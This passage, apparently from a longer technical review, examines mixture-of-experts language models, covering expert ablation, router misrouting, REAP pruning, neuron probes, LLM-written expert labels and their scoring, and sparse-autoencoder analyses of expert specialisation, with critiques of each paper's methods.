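Removing one expert can have a large effect on a particular prediction. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports that, for the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the largest effect the paper reports for removing a single expert, so it doesn't indicate the typical effect.

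*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces extremely large values in the hidden states of Qwen3-30B-A3B to one expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. A test that samples a few layers could miss such experts.

Athmaram and colleagues raised the probability of religious words by forcing the religion experts described earlier to run. When they instead removed one that the router had chosen naturally, that probability fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a matched control expert, but the confidence interval, from a fall of 0.62 points to a rise of 0.04, includes zero. An expert can therefore push the model towards a topic without being necessary for it, perhaps because other experts compensate.

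Removing a group of experts tests for this kind of compensation. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models the same factual questions in many languages. For each question, they looked for experts that had more weight in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They excluded experts that were active on many different questions, then disabled the remaining candidates, usually about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts. In more than 40% of cases, the model no longer answered correctly.

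The figure should be compared with a baseline because the models already failed on these questions in some languages, so an unrelated disturbance might also have changed some answers. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore ran a comparison with the questions shuffled. When they relaxed the rule that excluded frequently used experts, the model lost more answers in both conditions, so removing general-purpose experts can account for some of the losses. The model kept more than half of its answers, which suggests that much of the knowledge is stored redundantly or lies outside the experts they identified.

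### Are the chosen experts the best ones?

Ablation tests an expert by removing or replacing it. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared the router's whole selection of experts with other selections that had the same size and so required the same amount of computation. For each token in correct solutions to maths problems, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts to draw 32 alternative selections. They then ran the model with each alternative and recorded the probability it gave to the actual next token.

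They sorted tokens by the average probability under the alternatives: above 90% for "confident" tokens, above 50% and up to 90% for "ambiguous" ones, and at most 50% for "fragile" ones. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Router's selection is best of 33 | Probability with router's selection | Probability with best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
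| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The selections differ little in quality for confident tokens but a great deal for fragile ones. For fragile tokens, the router's selection is the best one less often than the 3% expected by chance. The pattern was similar in other layers and three other models.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. If experts 1 and 2 run, the loss measures how well that pair did, but not whether experts 1 and 3 would have done better. Load balancing doesn't provide this information either, because it uses only the router's scores and the overall use of each expert, so a poor choice can persist.

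The gap of 20 points for fragile tokens probably overstates how much a better router could gain, because Yoon and colleagues choose the best selection after seeing the right answer. If the probabilities for 33 selections were normally distributed with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would average about 61%, even if no selection were better in a way that the router could predict. They acknowledge that their measure may exaggerate the room for improvement.

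They therefore retrained only the last layer's router to prefer better selections of experts on difficult tokens. In two models, this slightly raised the chance of solving a competition problem within k attempts, for most values of k tested. Some of the poor choices could therefore be corrected without changing the experts, but the improvement was far smaller than the 20-point gap might suggest.

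These results limit what routing consistency can show, because a router can send the same kind of token to the same experts every time and still miss a better selection. An older result also suggests that much of the benefit of a sparse model doesn't depend on learned routing. When Dai and colleagues trained models with one active expert per token, the loss was 1.932 with hash routing and 1.881 with a learned router. A dense model with the same number of parameters per token had a loss of 2.060. Hash routing therefore achieved about 70% of the learned router's improvement over the dense model.

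### Deleting half the experts for code

Pruning for a single task is a much larger intervention. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, deleted a quarter or half of the experts in every layer without retraining the model afterwards. Their score for expert j is the average size of its weighted output over the tokens for which it runs:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖

Here gⱼ(x) is the router's weight and fⱼ(x) is the expert's output. For a single token, this is how far the layer's output moves when the expert is zeroed, such as 2.31 for expert 1 in the toy layer. Averaging only over tokens for which the expert runs protects experts that rarely run but contribute a lot when they do.

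REAP scored experts on programming text and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. The experiment then tested the models on code generation and compared REAP with ranking experts by how often they run and by activation norm.

| Model | Share deleted | Intact model | Use frequency | Activation norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
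| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

Deleting a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B gives nearly the same results whichever pruning rule is used, as the redundancy in OLMoE would suggest. But when half the experts are deleted from the two largest models, REAP keeps almost all of the accuracy, while pruning by use frequency destroys it. So the conclusion that most pruning rules work equally well doesn't extend to heavy pruning of these models.

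Code generation survives the loss of half the experts, perhaps because those experts specialise in something else, or perhaps because the model has plenty of spare capacity. Changing the text used to calculate the scores helps to separate these explanations. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code, accuracy on code collapsed, in some cases to zero. If the same experts were dispensable for every kind of text, the change would have mattered much less. Different kinds of text evidently depend on different experts. Similarly, the experts deleted from gpt-oss-20b mattered more for answers than for prompts.

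Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell more than accuracy on code. In Kimi-K2, it fell from 78.0% to 64.3% when REAP deleted half the experts. In the smaller models, using general web text instead of code to choose which experts to delete improved multiple-choice scores only slightly. Most of the drop in those models therefore probably came from losing so many experts rather than from using code to choose them, which makes the drop weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems.

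Successful pruning for code also does not identify individual "code experts". The pruned Qwen3-Coder model still has 80 experts per layer, and many of them may also serve other purposes. Because neurons for different domains share experts, Zhou and colleagues delete individual neurons instead of whole experts. On GLM-4.7-Flash with 75% of the capacity kept, their method scored an average of 2.91 percentage points higher than REAP across 11 tasks. This result covers only one model, but it fits the view that deleting an expert that one domain does not need can also remove neurons that another domain uses.

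## Tests of whether an expert can be described in words

People would take far too long to write descriptions of thousands of experts and check them against text, so researchers use language models for both jobs. One model, the explainer, reads passages in which an expert was active and writes a description of the expert. Another, the scorer, gets the description and a set of new passages, and predicts which of them activated the expert.

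The usual score is F1, the measure used earlier for segment predictions. Suppose the expert was active in 10 of 20 passages and the scorer picks nine, of which eight are correct. Its precision (the share of its picks that are right) is 8/9, and its recall (the share of active passages that it finds) is 8/10. F1 is 2 × 8/(9 + 10), or 0.84.

### Single neurons inside experts

Before labelling whole experts, Herbst and colleagues tested the neurons inside them with probes, small classifiers used to detect a concept from a model's internal values. Each probe uses only the k neurons in one expert or one dense feed-forward network whose average activity differs most between tokens with and without the concept. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept.

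Herbst and colleagues ran the probes on six sparse and six dense models. The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 program code elements and 10 simple text properties, such as containing a digit. With one neuron, the sparse models often came close to their best F1 with any number of neurons, while the dense models did much worse. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developers that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

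However, the way they chose the probes favours sparse models. For each concept and each k, they trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of a sparse one, then reported the best score. OLMo-7B's score is therefore the best of 32, one for each layer, while OLMoE's is the best of 1,024, from 64 experts in each of 16 layers. If probe scores in both models followed the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 32 would be about 0.10 above the average and the best of 1,024 about 0.16 above it, even though the neurons were equally clean.

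Each expert's probe also used only tokens that the router sent to that expert. From a sample of 5,000 tokens, an OLMoE expert receives about 625 on average, and the probe's test uses a quarter of those. Smaller tests give more variable scores, which raises the maximum score.

The filter can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. Herbst and colleagues balanced the sample before filtering and describe no rebalancing afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95. Picking the best expert for each concept would tend to select such cases, and the neuron's high score would then be due to the router's sorting of tokens.

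The same problem affects the comparison among sparse models. Herbst and colleagues report that neurons are cleaner in models with sparser routing, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, than in Mixtral, but Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from and Mixtral has 256. The advantage of sparse models may well be real, since the gap at k = 1 was large and appeared in all four groups of concepts. Measuring it would require choosing the expert on one set of tokens, testing it on another, and searching equally many groups of neurons in the dense model.

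The probes also provide little evidence about typical neurons. OLMoE's experts contain about a million neurons in total, but the single-neuron results come from at most 58 of them, one for each concept.

### Toy models of superposition

The expectation that sparse routing would produce cleaner neurons came partly from Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson's *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). They trained very small models to compress and reconstruct a list of numbers. Each number stands for a feature, a property that is usually absent from the input. Features are in superposition when their directions overlap.

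They measure the overlap by the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

D = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction in which the expert stores feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features. Two features stored as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have D = 1. Two features stored as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) share a dimension, and each has D = 0.5.

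With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, a dense model had the most superposition. Dividing the dimensions among 4, then 10, then 20 experts steadily reduced it. The dense model still reconstructed its input better, with a loss 0.03 to 0.08 lower, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction in superposition to network sparsity, the ratio of active to total experts. But the three sparse models in this experiment ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the number and size of the experts changed while the ratio hardly did. In another experiment, with one active expert out of one, two or three, the ratio and the number of experts changed together. The toy models therefore support the idea that many small experts reduce superposition, but they don't show that sparser routing does so by itself.

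The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean "with little superposition", which doesn't guarantee readable neurons. If an expert stores two features as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the directions are at right angles and D is 1 for both, but the first neuron responds equally to both features.

### Labels for whole experts

To label an expert, Herbst and colleagues looked for places where it changed the hidden state most, measured by the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. REAP averages the same quantity. They took 32-token passages from two million tokens of mixed text and kept the 40 with the highest peak value for each expert. The explainer received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made most likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The scorer received 10 of the remaining 20, plus 10 passages in which other experts in the same layer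 were active.

The labels cover every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 0.9. A scorer that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67, because half of the passages are positive.

These labels describe an expert at its most active. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages, so the 40 used for each expert are the top 0.06%. An OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of those two million tokens, and the test doesn't measure whether the label fits most of them.

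A label can also pass the test and still misdescribe what an expert does. The label for the names expert described earlier is "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", and its F1 is 0.88. But Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to fragments of spelling such as "iy" and "uru". One of its strong examples is "GuruFocus.com", a financial website. The label scores well because such fragments are common in names of the kind it describes.

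The explainer is told to give one precise hypothesis and to find the common thread across all the examples, so an expert with two unrelated roles can't get a label that covers both. This may explain one of the failures. In 11 of the explainer's 20 examples, the expert completed the abbreviation "i.e.", and the label described completing abbreviations. In others, the expert turned "An" into "Answers", "j" into "jungle", or a drive letter into the start of a file path. Every passage the scorer picked using the label was a positive one, but it found only 30% of the positive passages, for an F1 of 0.46.

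Herbst and colleagues attribute the problem to the explainer's focus on the most frequent word. That may be right, since the description "finishes a string from its first characters" would cover all of these examples. But someone who groups text by topic could just as reasonably call the expert polysemantic.

### Predicting which word an expert promotes

The second test of the labels concerns an expert's effect on the next word. For 10 random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, a language model used the label to write 20 short texts, which the researchers checked by hand. Each text has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

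Herbst and colleagues then ranked the layer's 64 experts by their direct contribution to the target's raw score, which they calculated by projecting each expert's output onto the target's vocabulary vector. The expert with the matching label usually ranked first or among the top eight. 80% of the time, the router did not select that expert on texts written for other experts.

The contrast between the two sets of texts is good evidence, because the router consistently selected the expert on texts that someone had written from the label alone. Each figure is less informative by itself. Only eight experts run for a token and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. On the other texts, 80% is about what an unrelated expert would show, because an OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens on average.

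Unlike the ablations in the previous section, this test doesn't remove or change any expert, although the paper calls it causal. It measures only what an expert adds directly to the final scores and leaves out the expert's effects through later layers.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, rather than specializing in domains or simply detecting particular words. Besides the LaTeX bracket closer, they describe an expert for Iranian geography in Qwen3-30B-A3B and an ERNIE expert that continues phrases after "and" or "or". They also cite their Jensen–Shannon score, but its rise with finer clusters supports their conclusion less than they suggest. The labels are better evidence that many experts have a narrow task on which their outputs are strongest.

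### Sparse autoencoders and two hypotheses

Lasy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *RouterInterp*. They split the Specialisation Hypothesis into two versions. Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert handles one coherent domain, such as medical text. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert handles a collection of small, unrelated topics.

They give two reasons to expect the second version. The first is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features that rarely occur together can share neurons. The second is that load balancing with a narrow scope mixes domains within each expert, as in the experiments with eight languages. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, which would normally include many domains, so the second reason applies to OLMoE only if its load was balanced over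 smaller groups of tokens than a full batch.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed a list of small topics that a person had not chosen in advance. They got it from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. With x for the hidden state, the calculation is:

z = TopK(W(x − b) + c),  x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the largest few entries and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. For example, a hidden state of two numbers could represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is ever present at a time, the state (−1, 1.74) means that feature 2 is present with strength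 2, even though there are more features than dimensions.

The autoencoders for OLMoE have 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token. Those for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 active. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as words for injuries.

These features carry a lot of information about routing. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers that used them to predict whether each expert would run had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the current token alone. In OLMoE, the figures were 0.74 and 0.56. This is to be expected, because an ordinary router is a linear map of the hidden state and the autoencoder reconstructs that state as a sum of directions.

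### How many topics an expert covers

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues picked the features that contribute most to its selection. They start from the expert's margin, which is its raw score minus the threshold it must exceed to be among the top k. A feature's contribution is approximately its strength times the effect of its direction on the margin. If a feature has strength 3, and each unit raises the expert's score by 0.5 and the threshold by 0.1, it contributes 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. They average the positive contributions over tokens for which the expert runs and subtract the average over tokens for which it doesn't.

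Lasy and colleagues then took the top 20 features of each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should all fall into one cluster if it handled a single topic, and into about 16.6 clusters on average if the features were random. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. They conclude that experts retain some thematic coherence but are far from having one domain each.

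The way features were assigned to experts could have affected the count. Each feature was assigned only to the expert with which it was most strongly associated, so that the lists would show how the experts differ. Suppose two experts both handle Korean, and the same 20 Korean features predict both. If each expert is assigned 10 of them, the other half of its list must consist of weaker features, which may concern anything. Both experts would then seem to cover several topics, although both specialize in Korean. Such overlap is likely because four experts run for every token in gpt-oss-20b and eight in OLMoE, so one feature can help to select several experts at once.

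The rule could also lower the count. If the same few general features, such as those for punctuation or code, were near the top of every expert's list, the rule would remove them from all lists but one. Lasy and colleagues do not report the count without the rule, so the size and direction of its effect are unknown.

The two reference points are uncertain as well. The figure of 16.6 assumes that all 50 clusters are the same size. If five large clusters held 60% of the features, random lists would cover only about 12 clusters, and the measured values would be close to chance. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline. The other reference point, a count of 1, assumes that a domain fits in one cluster. A broad domain such as law could easily take up several, for example court names, contracts and citations, and a perfect law expert would then have a count above 1.

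The count also gives every feature equal weight. An expert that receives 90% of its tokens because of one topic and 10% because of many others could have a higher count than expert C in the four-expert example, which receives law and news equally. Because the clusters group features by topic, an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, Python and web pages could look scattered even though it always does the same task. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens that need similar processing, but leave this for later work.

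Still, 11 clusters are hard to reconcile with one narrow topic per expert, and so are the descriptions. One expert in gpt-oss-20b runs for words about bruises and other injuries, names of electronic components, the ends of brand names, and punctuation in code and legal citations. Another responds both to C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, presented at ICML 2026, uses sparse autoencoders for another metric, the Semantic Specialization Index. The index both rises and falls during training, and it does not keep rising as models get better. The paper takes this as a sign that there is an optimal amount of specialisation. If so, a higher value is not always better, and comparing two models by the index alone would be misleading.

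Any metric of this kind depends on how well the autoencoder captures the hidden states. In *RouterInterp*, the features predicted routing worst in layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoders also left the most variance unexplained (19% to 23%). In the OLMoE layer used for the cluster count, 22% of the variance was unexplained.

### Why the same method scores above 0.8 and below 0.4

*RouterInterp* is also the name of a method for describing experts. For each of an expert's top 45 features, the explainer gets passages in which the feature is present, some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. It then writes one description covering all the distinct patterns. The scorer gets 15 passages in which the router sends at least one token to the expert and 85 in which it sends none.

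Lasy and colleagues used the same test on the method of Herbst and colleagues and on a simple lookup, which predicts "active" if any highlighted token in a passage is among the 100 tokens most often routed to the expert.

| Method | F1 in gpt-oss-20b | F1 in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

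A method whose labels mostly scored above 0.8 in its own evaluation therefore did worse than a list of tokens on the same OLMoE model. This is partly because F1 depends on the share of positive passages, just as it depended on the proportion of active experts for segment predictions.

| Scorer's answers | F1 if 50% are positive | F1 if 15% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Always "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
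| Correct for 80% of positives and 80% of negatives | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Correct for 90% of positives and 90% of negatives | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The change in proportions could thus lower an F1 of 0.8 to about 0.55 even if the labels were just as good. It doesn't explain the further drop to 0.383 and 0.305.

The two tests also use different language models and instructions. Herbst and colleagues ask the scorer whether the highlighted tokens fit the hypothesis. Lasy and colleagues' instructions stress avoiding false positives and require both the token and its context to match a specific pattern. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels produced by Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero. The other experts averaged about 0.38, close to the average in gpt-oss-20b.

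The most important difference is what a description has to explain. Herbst and colleagues describe the passages where an expert writes most strongly to the hidden state. Lasy and colleagues test whether a description predicts when the router selects the expert, even if the expert then contributes little. An expert could close LaTeX brackets whenever it has a large effect and also run for thousands of ordinary tokens on which it does very little. "Closes LaTeX brackets" would then describe its main effect well but predict its routing poorly, so the two papers could reach different conclusions about the same expert and both be correct.

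This is probably only part of the explanation. Lasy and colleagues also showed the explainer passages ranked by the router's score instead of by the expert's effect. The average F1 in gpt-oss-20b was 0.417, only slightly above the 0.383 for Herbst and colleagues' method. Choosing examples by routing was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from grouping the examples by feature. A set of top examples, however ranked, tends to show an expert's most prominent pattern and miss the others. Testing both kinds of description on tokens drawn from the whole range of an expert's effect, from negligible to strongest, would compare the two accounts directly.

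RouterInterp's scores are well above 0.26 but far from perfect. With the sparser of the two autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, a scorer would correctly pick about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly pick about 11 of the 85 negative ones, so about half of the picks would be wrong.

The negative passages may also make the test easier than real prediction. In both models, each expert receives an average of 12.5% of tokens. If routing were independent from token to token, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would have no tokens routed to a given expert. The actual share is higher because tokens in the same passage tend to go to the same experts, but a passage with no tokens for an expert is still likely to be unusually far from that expert's topics.

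To check the language model's scoring, two people each judged 150 passages for 25 experts. They agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the model agreed with them 86% of the time. The model is therefore about as reliable as a person at this task. The two people may have disagreed partly because a description that lists many separate patterns is hard to apply.

An interpretable expert also needs a short description. Using 45 features instead of 25 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer but raised F1 by only about 0.03. A list of every topic an expert handles might predict its routing very well but give a reader little understanding of it.

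### Descriptions that fit anything

A description can score well because it is vague. "Technical text with punctuation" fits many passages, whichever expert it was written for. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, correct for this by scoring each set of passages a second time with a description borrowed from elsewhere in the same layer. With r for the score of the correct description and q for the score of the borrowed one, they report:

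specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q)

If the correct description scores 0.60 and the borrowed one 0.20, specificity is 0.50. It is zero if the borrowed description works equally well.

They applied this to coordinates, the individual numbers in the vector that a layer adds to the hidden state. The explainer read the 20 passages with the highest values of a coordinate, and the scorer rated how well the description fitted the next 20. As a second control, they rotated the output vectors at random and repeated the test. Rotation keeps all the information but replaces each coordinate with a mixture of all of them. If the mixtures are equally easy to describe, the coordinates that the model learned are not special.

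One study compared a dense model, a standard sparse model and its own design, in which each expert reads the whole hidden state but writes to a single coordinate that no other expert in the layer can use.

| Model | Coordinates | Raw score | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Original | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense | Rotated | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Standard sparse | Original | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
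| Standard sparse | Rotated | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |
| One coordinate per expert | Original | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| One coordinate per expert | Rotated | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |

On the original coordinates, the standard sparse model has the highest raw score but the lowest specificity. Its specificity is low because borrowed descriptions fit its passages almost as well as the correct ones. Random mixtures of its coordinates are no harder to describe than the coordinates themselves.

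This result is compatible with the finding that experts have recognisable tasks. In a standard sparse model, all the active experts write to the same coordinates, so each coordinate combines the outputs of many experts. A coordinate corresponds to one expert only in the new design, where the descriptions are much more specific. The scores come from one trained model of each kind and, like the labels of Herbst and colleagues, cover only the strongest examples.

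The controls are still useful for judging expert labels. The negative passages in Herbst and colleagues' test partly replace a borrowed description, because a vague label would match them too and lower the precision. Their test has no counterpart to the rotation. One could add it by taking a random direction in the hidden state, treating it as the router row of an imaginary expert, and labeling the passages that score highest on it. Similar hidden states get similar scores from any linear router, so the top passages for a random direction may also have something in common. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of an F1 above 0.8 comes from what the model learned about dividing work among experts.

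### Models built for interpretability

In a separate experiment, Mankash and colleagues trained small models on artificial data in which the right prediction depended on which of 32 known hidden causes was at work. The choice of experts carried almost as much information about the cause in the standard sparse design (2.97 nats) as in their new design (3.01), out of a possible 3.47, so routing metrics could not have distinguished the two. However, individual output coordinates were more closely tied to single causes in the new design.

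Their language model predicted text less well than the standard sparse model. After training on 10 billion tokens, it had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.220 for the standard model, which amounts to about 22% higher perplexity. The dense model did slightly worse than both, at 2.452. The standard sparse model had a third more parameters than theirs, so part of the gap may come from size rather than design.

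Two earlier designs, Monet and MoE-X, try to reduce polysemanticity in different ways. Monet uses far more experts. Lasy and colleagues say it shows that routing becomes more monosemantic as the number of experts grows, but that designs with very many experts exceed the number that makes the best use of a training budget. MoE-X keeps its experts wide but encourages few of their neurons to be active at once, which Chaudhari and colleagues describe as a way to reduce polysemanticity inside the expert. With more experts, each has fewer topics to cover, and sparsity within an expert can keep its remaining topics on separate neurons.

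A rough calculation suggests that ordinary models are far from having one topic per expert. If OLMoE's 64 experts divided the 32,768 features of its autoencoder equally, with no overlap, each would have 512. With 384 routed experts, as in a layer of DeepSeek-V4, each would have about 85. The researcher chooses the number of features when training the autoencoder, and choosing more would make any expert look more polysemantic.
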